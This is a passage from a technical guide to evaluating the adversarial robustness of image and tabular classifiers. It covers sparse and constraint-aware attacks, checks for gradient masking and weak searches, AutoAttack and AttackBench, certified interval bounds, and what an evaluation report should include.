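A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.03 adds 0.47 and a change of 0.003 adds 0.01. Making a large change larger adds almost nothing, whereas an ℓ1 penalty would keep increasing.

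The smooth count alone leaves small changes in every feature. After each gradient step, the attack therefore clips the input to the valid range and sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. It leaves larger changes as they are, whereas soft-thresholding would shrink them. The attack raises τ to remove more changes when the model misclassifies the input, and lowers it otherwise. Adjusting τ replaces a search for the penalty weight. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for every model.

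σ-zero was compared with other attacks that look for small perturbations, including the elastic-net attack (EAD), FMN and BB, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original. The table shows the median number of changed colour values for four of the models.

| Model | EAD | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust to ℓ∞ attacks | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
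| CIFAR-10, robust to ℓ1 attacks | 800 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, robust to ℓ∞ attacks | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

BB came close to σ-zero but took 178 seconds per image on the last model, while σ-zero took 5.7. The EAD column shows that an ℓ1 penalty can keep the total change small and still alter hundreds of values. The algorithm matters as well as the norm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that ℓ1-APGD changed more values on most models than the AFW attack, which used nearly the same norm.

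*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents GRS, a newer attack that changes a fixed number of pixels. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to pick which changed pixels to swap for others. It sets each new pixel's colour values to 0 or 1 according to the signs of the gradient, much like a sign step that moves each feature to its limit. It keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. When it accepted every swap instead, 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images remained correctly classified.

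On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, with up to 20 pixels changed, robust accuracy was 3% to 12% under GRS and 19% to 37% under σ-zero. On ImageNet, with up to 50 pixels changed, GRS was stronger on three of five models and about equal on the other two. Part of the gap may arise because σ-zero is designed to change as few separate colour values as possible, while the budget in this test is a number of pixels. A pixel with one changed value uses as much of that budget as a pixel with three.

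## Handling constraints that intervals cannot express

An input can satisfy every interval and still be impossible. Suppose the lender in the credit-scoring example also records the applicant's yearly loan repayments, fixed at 20 thousand dollars, and has two 0-or-1 features for whether the applicant is employed and whether they are self-employed. These features don't affect the score. An attack could then produce the following application.

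| Feature | Interval | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | [0, 90] | 90 |
| Repayments | [20, 20] | 20 |
| Debt | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.4 |
| Accounts | [2, 10] | 2.5 |
| Employed | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Self-employed | [0, 1] | 1 |

The number of accounts must be a whole number, not two and a half, and the form allows only one type of employment. Debt is the share of income spent on repayments, so it should be 20/90, or about 0.22. Even if the lender's model approved this application, we would not learn what a real applicant could achieve.

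### Whole numbers and categories

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe TabPGD as rounding a count to the nearest whole number after each step. This cancels any move smaller than half a unit unless the attack also keeps an unrounded copy. With steps of 0.4, the unrounded number of accounts would go from 6 to 6.4, 6.8 and 7.2, and the model would receive 6, 7 and 7.

The order of rounding and clipping matters too. With a budget of 1/30 of the range, the number of accounts can vary from 4.67 to 7.33. TabPGD rounds first, so a count rounded to 8 would then be clipped to 7.33, which is not a whole number. Clipping first can produce a value above the limit, because a count clipped to an upper limit of 7.6 would round to 8. The evaluator can avoid both problems by rounding the limits inwards before the attack, here to [5, 7].

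Rounding doesn't work for categories, because (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) would become (1, 1, 0), which is two categories at once. Switching from category a to category b lowers a's number from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the linear estimate of the gain in loss is g_b − g_a, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to each number. This estimate is largest when b has the largest derivative, so TabPGD adds up the derivatives from all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total.

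| Category | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Self-employed | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Retired | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The choice would be "retired" based on the latest gradient alone, but it is "self-employed" based on the total. Like momentum, the total prevents a brief reversal from changing the choice. It is still only a linear estimate, so it may be inaccurate for a jump as large as a change of category. For a feature with few categories, the evaluator can try each one and measure the loss directly.

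Some networks, including TabNet, convert each category into a list of learned numbers called an embedding. For these networks, Ben-Tov and colleagues moved the embedding along the gradient and then chose the category with the nearest embedding.

### Three ways to handle a relation between features

For a relation such as debt = repayments/income, an attack can penalise violations in its loss, recompute one feature from the others after each step, or pass the finished result to a solver. The table shows feature values each approach could produce for the applicant, with accounts at 2 in every row.

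| Treatment | Income | Debt | Score | Relation holds | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.40 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Penalty with a weight of 1 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Recompute debt after clipping | 90 | 0.22 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| Solver that adjusts income | 50 | 0.40 | −0.7 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row is a possible application within the limits, and the lender refuses it. Debt cannot go below 0.4, so income cannot go above 20/0.4 = 50, and no feasible application scores higher than −0.7. With the box alone, it seemed that the model could barely be fooled, but no application in the box that also satisfies the relation can fool it.

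### Penalties in the loss

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi et al., 2021) converts each constraint into a function that is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation.

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if positive, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | The absolute difference between a and b |
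| a is one of several allowed values | The distance to the nearest allowed value |
| Two constraints must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two constraints must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

Their attack, C-PGD, takes sign steps that raise the model's loss minus the sum of these penalties. It uses gradients only for the convex penalties and handles the other constraints in a repair step. It projects last, which keeps the result within the budget, but projecting a repaired feature can break the relation that the repair restored.

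A penalty doesn't guarantee that any relation holds. In the credit example, the impossible application violates the relation by 0.18, so with a weight of 1 its penalised score is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, still higher than the best feasible application's −0.7. The feasible application scores higher only if the weight is above 4.5. Even then, an attack that had already reached an income of 90 would stay there unless the weight was above about 8.1, because each further unit of income adds 0.02 to the score and only about 0.0025 to the violation. If the weight is too high, an attack may preserve the relations without ever changing the model's answer.

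Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD on loan data from the company Lending Club. One of the ten relations in these data links the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

Ordinary PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of inputs but never satisfied all the constraints. C-PGD satisfied them on 61.7% of inputs and fooled the network on 22.0%, but did both on only 9.85%. If the two outcomes were independent, C-PGD would have done both on about 13.6% of inputs, so the two aims seem to have conflicted.

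On data about botnets, networks of hijacked computers, C-PGD had no feasible successes. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relations in the data, whose penalties pull the search in different directions. MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines candidate inputs, showed that the models were not robust, with a feasible success rate of 97.5% on the loan data and 100% on the botnet data.

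### Recomputing dependent features

CAPGD, the gradient attack introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, keeps C-PGD's penalties but adds Auto-PGD's step rule and momentum. It runs once from the original input and once from a random point. After each projection, it recomputes every feature that a constraint defines as a formula of other features. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000, this step changes the instalment to $298.93.

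This repair restores equations but not inequalities, such as the rule that a host name cannot be longer than the web address containing it. Recomputing a feature may also make the model's answer correct again. Because the repair comes after projection, it can take a feature past its limit, as happened with debt in the example. The final check therefore accepts a result only if the model is wrong, every constraint holds and the perturbation is within the budget.

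The attack could also discard a valid adversarial example before this check, because CAPGD returns the point with the highest loss after subtracting penalties. Suppose it finds a feasible misclassified point with a loss of 0.9, then an infeasible one with a loss of 3 and a penalty of 0.5. The attack would return the second point, since 2.5 is higher than 0.9, and the check would reject it. Saving any feasible misclassified point found during the run would prevent this.

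When a formula is simple, the evaluator can substitute it into the model before computing the gradient. With debt replaced by 20/income, the gradient of the score with respect to income is 0.02 + 4 × 20/40² = 0.07 at an income of 40. If the attack treated income and debt as separate features, the gradient for income would be only 0.02. The substitution also turns the limits on debt into limits on income, from 33.3 to 50, so the only constraints left are intervals and ordinary clipping is enough.

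### How much each part of CAPGD contributes

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* used four datasets, five neural-network architectures and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and ran C-PGD and CAPGD for ten steps. It attacked one class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses, and counted any output that broke a constraint as a failed attack. If the distance includes one-hot categories, switching a category changes the input by √2, or about 1.41, so this budget would rule out any switch.

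On the phishing-address data, TabTransformer, a transformer designed for tables, had a robust accuracy of 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Across all datasets and models, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 inputs where both C-PGD and LowProFool failed. C-PGD succeeded on only 132 inputs and LowProFool on only 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of these too.

An appendix reports results for CAPGD with one component removed at a time. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, averaged over the five architectures. It omits the botnet data, on which CAPGD had no success. The hospital data concern the survival of intensive-care patients.

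| Attack | Phishing addresses | Loans | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 67.7 | 76.5 |
| C-PGD | 91.4 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| CAPGD | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 |
| CAPGD without repair at each step | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| CAPGD without the start at the original | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 |
| CAPGD without the random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| CAPGD without adaptive steps | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 |

Adaptive steps mattered most on the phishing and hospital data. Repair gave a 12-point improvement on the loan data and none on the other two, probably because the loan data contain equations such as the instalment formula. The phishing constraints are inequalities and if-then rules, which the repair doesn't handle. Both starting points helped on all three datasets. The appendix doesn't test momentum separately, so its contribution is unknown.

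Removing any one component of CAPGD still left it far stronger than C-PGD, so no single component explains the gap. C-PGD's step schedule may partly explain it. In a ten-step run, the first step is a tenth of the budget and each later step is a tenth of the one before. If the steps have these nominal lengths, they add up to only about 11% of the budget, so C-PGD could never get far from the original input.

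### Repair with a solver

CaFA completes its gradient attack before dealing with relations between features. It then uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Z3 can change up to half of the features, starting with those the rules restrict least, while the others keep the values the attack gave them. CaFA uses a binary search to keep the number of features Z3 can change small.

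If Z3 finds a solution, that solution satisfies every rule and limit in the list, but there may be no solution. The list also doesn't constrain the model's answer, so the repair can turn a successful attack into a failed one. This happened when Simonetto and colleagues combined ordinary PGD with a solver. On the botnet data, every repaired input satisfied the constraints, but the network classified all of them correctly.

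CaFA kept more of its successes, perhaps because TabPGD broke fewer rules and left the solver less to change. CaFA's rules come from a program that searches the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur. Ben-Tov and colleagues used about 5,000 of these rules for each dataset. The table shows the results for standard neural networks as percentages of inputs. For these results, CaFA was also set to change as few features as possible.

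| Data | Stage | Model wrong | Rules satisfied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | Before repair | 94.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| | After repair | 63.5 | 93.3 | 58.5 |
| Bank customers | Before repair | 78.1 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| | After repair | 44.7 | 66.4 | 27.3 |
| Personal incomes | Before repair | 87.5 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| | After repair | 65.2 | 61.7 | 32.4 |

The solver lowered the attack's misclassification rate by 22 to 33 points but raised its feasible success rate by 11 to 12 points. The feasible success rates are much lower here than the 83% to 88% the same attack achieved in the earlier comparison with PGD, because that comparison used a looser set of learned rules. When Ben-Tov and colleagues altered bank records to make them impossible, the looser rules rejected 7.9% of them and the stricter rules rejected 75.1%.

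The stricter rules also rejected about 12% of genuine bank customers in the test data, so an attack that changed nothing would fail the feasibility check on those customers. Varying the number of rules on the bank data changed CaFA's feasible success rate from about 78% to about 30%, with no change to the model. A feasible success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the rules are.

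Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether CaFA's results were possible in practice, using 11 real phishing pages. For about 55% of the pages, they could build a working version that matched the attack's output and evaded the detector, though with so few pages the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. Adding the learned rules and the solver gave no improvement over changing only a few features, because the rules missed some of the finer relations between features.

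### Wider tests of tabular models

*TabAttackBench* compares five attacks, including PGD and DeepFool, on four models and eleven datasets. It counts every misclassification as a success, even if the altered input is impossible, so its success rates do not measure how often the attacks succeed with feasible inputs.

In the benchmark's tests on neural networks, PGD changed about half of the numbers that encode categories, while the other attacks changed almost none. PGD's random start is a likelier cause than its projection, the cause *TabAttackBench* gives. The iterated sign attack in the same tests also clips its results, yet it changed almost none of these numbers. For numbers that start at 0 or 1, clipping cancels about half of the random changes, as it does for black pixels. The rest leave fractions such as 0.2, which are not valid categories.

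The benchmark also uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how many altered inputs are statistical outliers. On the income data, nearly all results of the three sign-based attacks were outliers, compared with 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 20% to 46% for DeepFool. These rates do not measure how many inputs are impossible, because an application with 2.5 accounts might be close to the average and a genuine applicant might be very unusual.

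In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used attacks that check constraints to test TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two transformers pretrained on artificial tables. These models classify a new row by reading a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. The attacks were CAPGD and CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD failed. The researchers left out CaFA because its rule mining could not handle so many constraints.

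The table gives robust accuracy in percent. STG, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, was the most robust of the specialised models overall.

| Data | Attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | CAPGD | 47.6 | 82.9 | 71.5 |
| | CAA | 25.2 | 20.2 | 56.9 |
| Loans | CAPGD | 22.4 | 18.5 | 56.1 |
| | CAA | 9.0 | 10.2 | 52.6 |
| Hospital | CAPGD | 49.2 | 38.2 | 64.2 |
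| | CAA | 30.8 | 30.5 | 63.6 |

Both foundation models were much less robust than STG under CAA, although some specialised models did even worse. TabNet, for example, kept only 5.5% accuracy on the hospital data. On the phishing data, an evaluator who used only CAPGD would have ranked TabICL above STG, even though TabICL was far less robust under CAA.

The choice of attack also mattered for defence. Djilani and colleagues replaced examples in the model's context with adversarial ones and left its parameters unchanged. On the loan data, examples made by CAA raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2%. Examples made by CAPGD raised accuracy under CAA only to 14.7%, although accuracy under CAPGD reached 42.0%.

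## Checking whether the attack has found what there is to find

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and the result looks the same either way. In the malware example, no attack limited to changes of ±0.1 could have succeeded. In the credit example, ten sign steps of 1 unit failed even though the box contained an application that the lender's model approves. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the evaluator has to look for signs that the search missed a successful attack.

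Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out most of the checks below in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

### Every output lies in its box

The first check compares each output with its limits in the original units. The checking code should be separate from the attack and compute the limits from the original input. If an output lies outside its box, the attack has probably mixed up units, for example by applying a budget in dollars to a standardised income. It may also have recentred the box on the current point after each step.

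An attack can also stay within its limits when the limits themselves are wrong. Setting every budget to zero exposes many such mistakes, because a correct attack must then return the original inputs and leave accuracy unchanged. Code that clips standardised features to between 0 and 1 would fail this test.

It also helps to record the largest move each feature makes across all inputs. If a feature never comes near its limits, its step may be too small for its units, as with income in the credit example, or the model may not use that feature.

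### The loss rises and levels off

If the loss is still climbing at the last step, the attack needs larger steps or more of them. If it never moves, the gradient may have vanished. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the model's score for label i, pᵢ is the probability of that label, y is the correct label and the sum runs over the wrong labels. Suppose the correct label's score is 110 higher than any other. Each wrong label then has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing which label wins.

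Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% accuracy on clean images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss lowered the model's accuracy only to 79.7%. The same attack lowered it to 41.2% when it used a loss based on rescaled gaps between scores and targeted specific wrong labels.

Small but nonzero derivatives can stall an attack that uses raw steps, but not one that uses sign steps. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence whose designers had measured 77% accuracy under an attack of 50 raw steps. Normalising the gradient and doubling the number of steps reduced the accuracy to 1%.

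A vanishing gradient is one form of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking as a situation where the gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of unhelpful gradient. The table adds a remedy for each and an example from Pintor and colleagues, who tested 100 images per model.

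| Gradient | Example of a cause | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong | JPEG compression of the input | Compress as usual, but treat the derivative of this step as 1 | 74% to 1% |
| Random | Random changes to each image | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32% to 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | Probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 | Use the scores instead of the probabilities | 95% to 1% |

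The first two repairs also included other improvements to the attack, so the remedy in the table may not account for the whole drop. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models, so masking does not require an unusual component.

A simple test for noisy gradients is to compute the loss at 100 random points very close to the input. Pintor and colleagues treat an average change in the loss of 10% or more as a warning.

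### A smooth loss curve does not measure robustness

A loss curve that rises and levels off shows that the attack has stopped making much progress, but it gives little information about how robust the model is. Durgule recorded 20-step attacks on three Fashion-MNIST models, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each. Two of the models had adversarial training, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows accuracy in percent on the full test set.

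| Training | Clean images | Attack with ε = 0.1 | Attack with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, which ended 0.052 apart. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap in their accuracy at ε = 0.2. But the curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the models' accuracy differs by only about two points, so we would expect similar curves.

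At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although Durgule's summary describes the gradient directions as similar too. The model trained at 0.2 had less steady gradients and was more robust.

The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the models more clearly. The ordinary model typically failed at the first step, the model trained at 0.1 failed at steps spread across the run, and many images survived all 20 steps on the model trained at 0.2. This is partly true by definition, because robust accuracy also counts the images that survive. All three models share one small architecture with two convolutional layers, so larger networks may behave differently, and each recorded attack had a single start.

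### Success does not fall as the intervals widen

Widening the intervals adds points to the box and removes none, so a perfect attack could never become less successful. If the measured success rate falls, the search has become worse.

In the ℓ2 tests of *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CAA, which combines CAPGD with the genetic search MOEVA, found fewer adversarial examples on the loan data with a larger budget. When the budget rose from 1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG. An evaluator can prevent this by starting each wider search from the best point of the narrower one.

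With very wide intervals, the attack should succeed almost every time, because it can at least turn the input into a real example of another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a model kept 16% accuracy under a momentum attack that could set every pixel to any value, and attributes this to gradient masking under cross-entropy loss.

Pintor and colleagues applied this check to six published robust models, running attacks without a budget on ten inputs for each. The attacks failed on all ten inputs for one model and on two to five for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the evaluations of these models are unreliable. That may be too strong, because a search that gets stuck far from the original input can still work well inside a small box. The failures are still a good reason to try another loss function.

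When a box has unequal intervals, the steps have to grow with the intervals, or they will be too small to cross them. For this test, the evaluator should also let the fixed and one-way features change in both directions and suspend any rules that link features. Otherwise, a model that relies on features the attacker cannot change may stay accurate however wide the other intervals become, even if the attack is working properly.

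### More steps and restarts add little

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence whose designers had reported 48% accuracy against an attack with only ten steps, and found that accuracy fell to zero with 100 steps. The number of restarts needs the same check, since the models trained with logit pairing looked robust until the attack had thousands of starts.

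A stable result can still be wrong if every run gets stuck in the same way. One way to find out is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Sample some points well inside the feasible region and others on its boundary.
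3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, and skip the input if it cannot do so perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new model. Every sampled boundary point is now an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one.
5. Run a random search with about as many queries. If it succeeds just as often, the test is too easy.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the planted examples may be easier to find than those in the original model.

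### An attack without gradients does no better

An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that sees only the model's outputs, so it should succeed more often. If it doesn't, the evaluator should first suspect gradient masking. The evaluator should also compare the two attacks input by input, because they can have the same average success rate but fail on different inputs.

Square Attack, a gradient-free attack, makes random changes and keeps those that improve its loss. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, it reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 40.0% and 32.3%. A defence can still be useful when the gap is smaller. Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, but by only two points. Comparing with a gradient-free attack is less useful for models that behave randomly, since randomness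 can defeat gradient-free attacks too.

The botnet data in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* show how misleading a gradient attack can be on its own. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and its last column is for CAA with a longer search. CAPGD found no adversarial examples, so the whole drop in accuracy came from MOEVA.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA, 100 iterations | CAA, 1,000 search iterations |
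|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

An evaluator using only CAPGD would have concluded that all five models were perfectly robust. Increasing CAPGD's steps from ten to 100 would not have helped, since doing so made no difference to CAA's results on these data. The genetic search needed a separate convergence check, because RLN still looked robust after 100 iterations, but its accuracy was 24.1% after 200 and zero after 1,000.

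CAPGD may have failed here not because of masked gradients but because it often changed the model's answer while breaking at least one of the data's 360 relations every time, which counts as a failed attack. Reporting wrong answers and broken relations separately would show whether this happened. The results for TabTransformer and STG are consistent with either real robustness or two failed searches.

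### AutoAttack and later tools

In 2020, Croce and Hein showed how often published evaluations had fallen short. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works
- Square Attack

An input counts as robust under AutoAttack only if the model withstands all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with fixed settings on over 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49 models without randomness. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, while Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

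No single attack was reliable enough to replace the full set. In its worst case, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. That gap reached 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD.

AutoAttack is still commonly used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, also uses it and flags a result when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. Newer attacks are designed to be as reliable with less computation. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) base their loss on the gap between probabilities instead of scores. They report that their attack outperforms earlier individual attacks, and they used it to evaluate ImageNet models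 on a million images.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, rank attacks instead of models. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each one 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each model, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and compute

score = (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − A*).

Here A is the area under the attack's curve, and A₀ is what that area would be if accuracy never fell. A* is the area under the curve that uses the smallest successful perturbation any attack found for each image. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every image. With ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, ordinary Auto-PGD 97.5% and an iterated sign attack 94.6%. No attack reached 100% in any category, which supports using several attacks.

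In AttackBench, an attack's implementation mattered as much as its algorithm. With ℓ∞ budgets on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. With ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9% in the original code but 26% in another library, whose default of five starts used up the allowed passes too soon. AttackBench covers only image classifiers, and its best known result is limited by the attacks it includes.

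### Certified bounds over a box

The checks above can expose a weak attack, but they cannot show that a box contains no adversarial examples. A certificate can show this by bounding the model's scores over every input in the box. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere within those bounds, no attack within the box can succeed.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the reverse. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative limit with zero. The calculation is the same when the input intervals have different widths.

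Interval bounds can be too pessimistic because they ignore how units vary together. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a model is correct when its score is positive:

s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, where h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5).

The true minimum of s is 0.1, so the model is always correct. Interval bounds put h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, which gives a lower bound on s of 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is negative, so it does not certify the model. It is too low because it combines the values of h₁ at x = 0 and h₂ at x = 1.

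Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines in x. Here h₁ equals x, and h₂ is never above 0.5x, so s is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. This proves the model is correct everywhere in the interval. In a large network, the errors from these lines build up and loosen the bounds.

Certificates and attacks approach the true figure from opposite sides:

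certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The original paper had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, so most of the earlier gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack came from a weak attack.

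Such a small gap is unusual. The designers had trained that model to be easy to certify, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that certification often worked only for networks built for it. A certificate also covers only the inputs tested, so it guarantees nothing about new ones.

When constraints link the features, a certificate for the whole box also covers every feasible input in it. However, an infeasible input can prevent the box from being certified. In the credit example with the debt relation, the box cannot be certified because it contains an approved application, even though that application is impossible.

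### What to report

Small omissions can make an attack impossible to repeat. Carlini and colleagues mention one re-evaluation of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. They recommend releasing the code and the exact model tested. The report should also state:

- the limits of every feature in its original units, and how the evaluator chose them
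- how the code prepares the inputs, and on which scale the attack takes its steps
- the loss, the update rule, the step size for each feature, and the number of steps and starts
- how the attack handles categories, whole numbers and relations, and whether it does so before or after clipping
- the library, its version and any settings left at their defaults
- how the evaluator tuned the attack, and on which data
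- the results of the checks, including any that failed

Success also needs to be defined carefully. If a model classifies 80% of inputs correctly before the attack and 60% afterwards, the attack has succeeded on 25% of the inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Counting all wrong answers as successes would give 40%.

Publishing each original input with its altered version and the model's answer is also worthwhile, because other researchers can then check, without rerunning the attack, that each feature's change stays within its limit. They can then combine the results with those of their own attacks, input by input.
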